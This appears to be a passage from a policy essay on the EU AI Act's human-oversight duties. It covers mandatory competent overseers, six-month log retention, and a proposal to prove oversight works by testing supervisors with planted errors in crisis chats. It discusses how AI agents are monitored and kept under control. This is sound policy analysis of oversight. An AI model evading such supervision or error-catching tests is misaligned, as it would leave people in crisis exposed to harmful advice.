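There is still a good case for making oversight mandatory. Under Article 26, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone then has the right to stop the agent on a Saturday night without first finding a director. The company also has to pay for the role, which it might otherwise cut after a few quiet months. Fines for breaking this duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

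The Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could help people who were harmed show what the agent did and whether anyone intervened. Green's supporters could fairly reply that a law can require logs and compensation without requiring a supervisor. But logs can't stop an agent that is giving dangerous advice, and compensation comes only after someone has been harmed.

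Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. The Commission could include the evidence requirement in its guidelines on Article 14. A company that wants one person to supervise twelve crisis chats would then have to test that arrangement with planted errors and show what share its supervisors caught in time. If they caught very few, naming another supervisor would not be enough, and the company would have to reduce the number of chats per supervisor, restrict what the agent may do or keep it out of crisis work.
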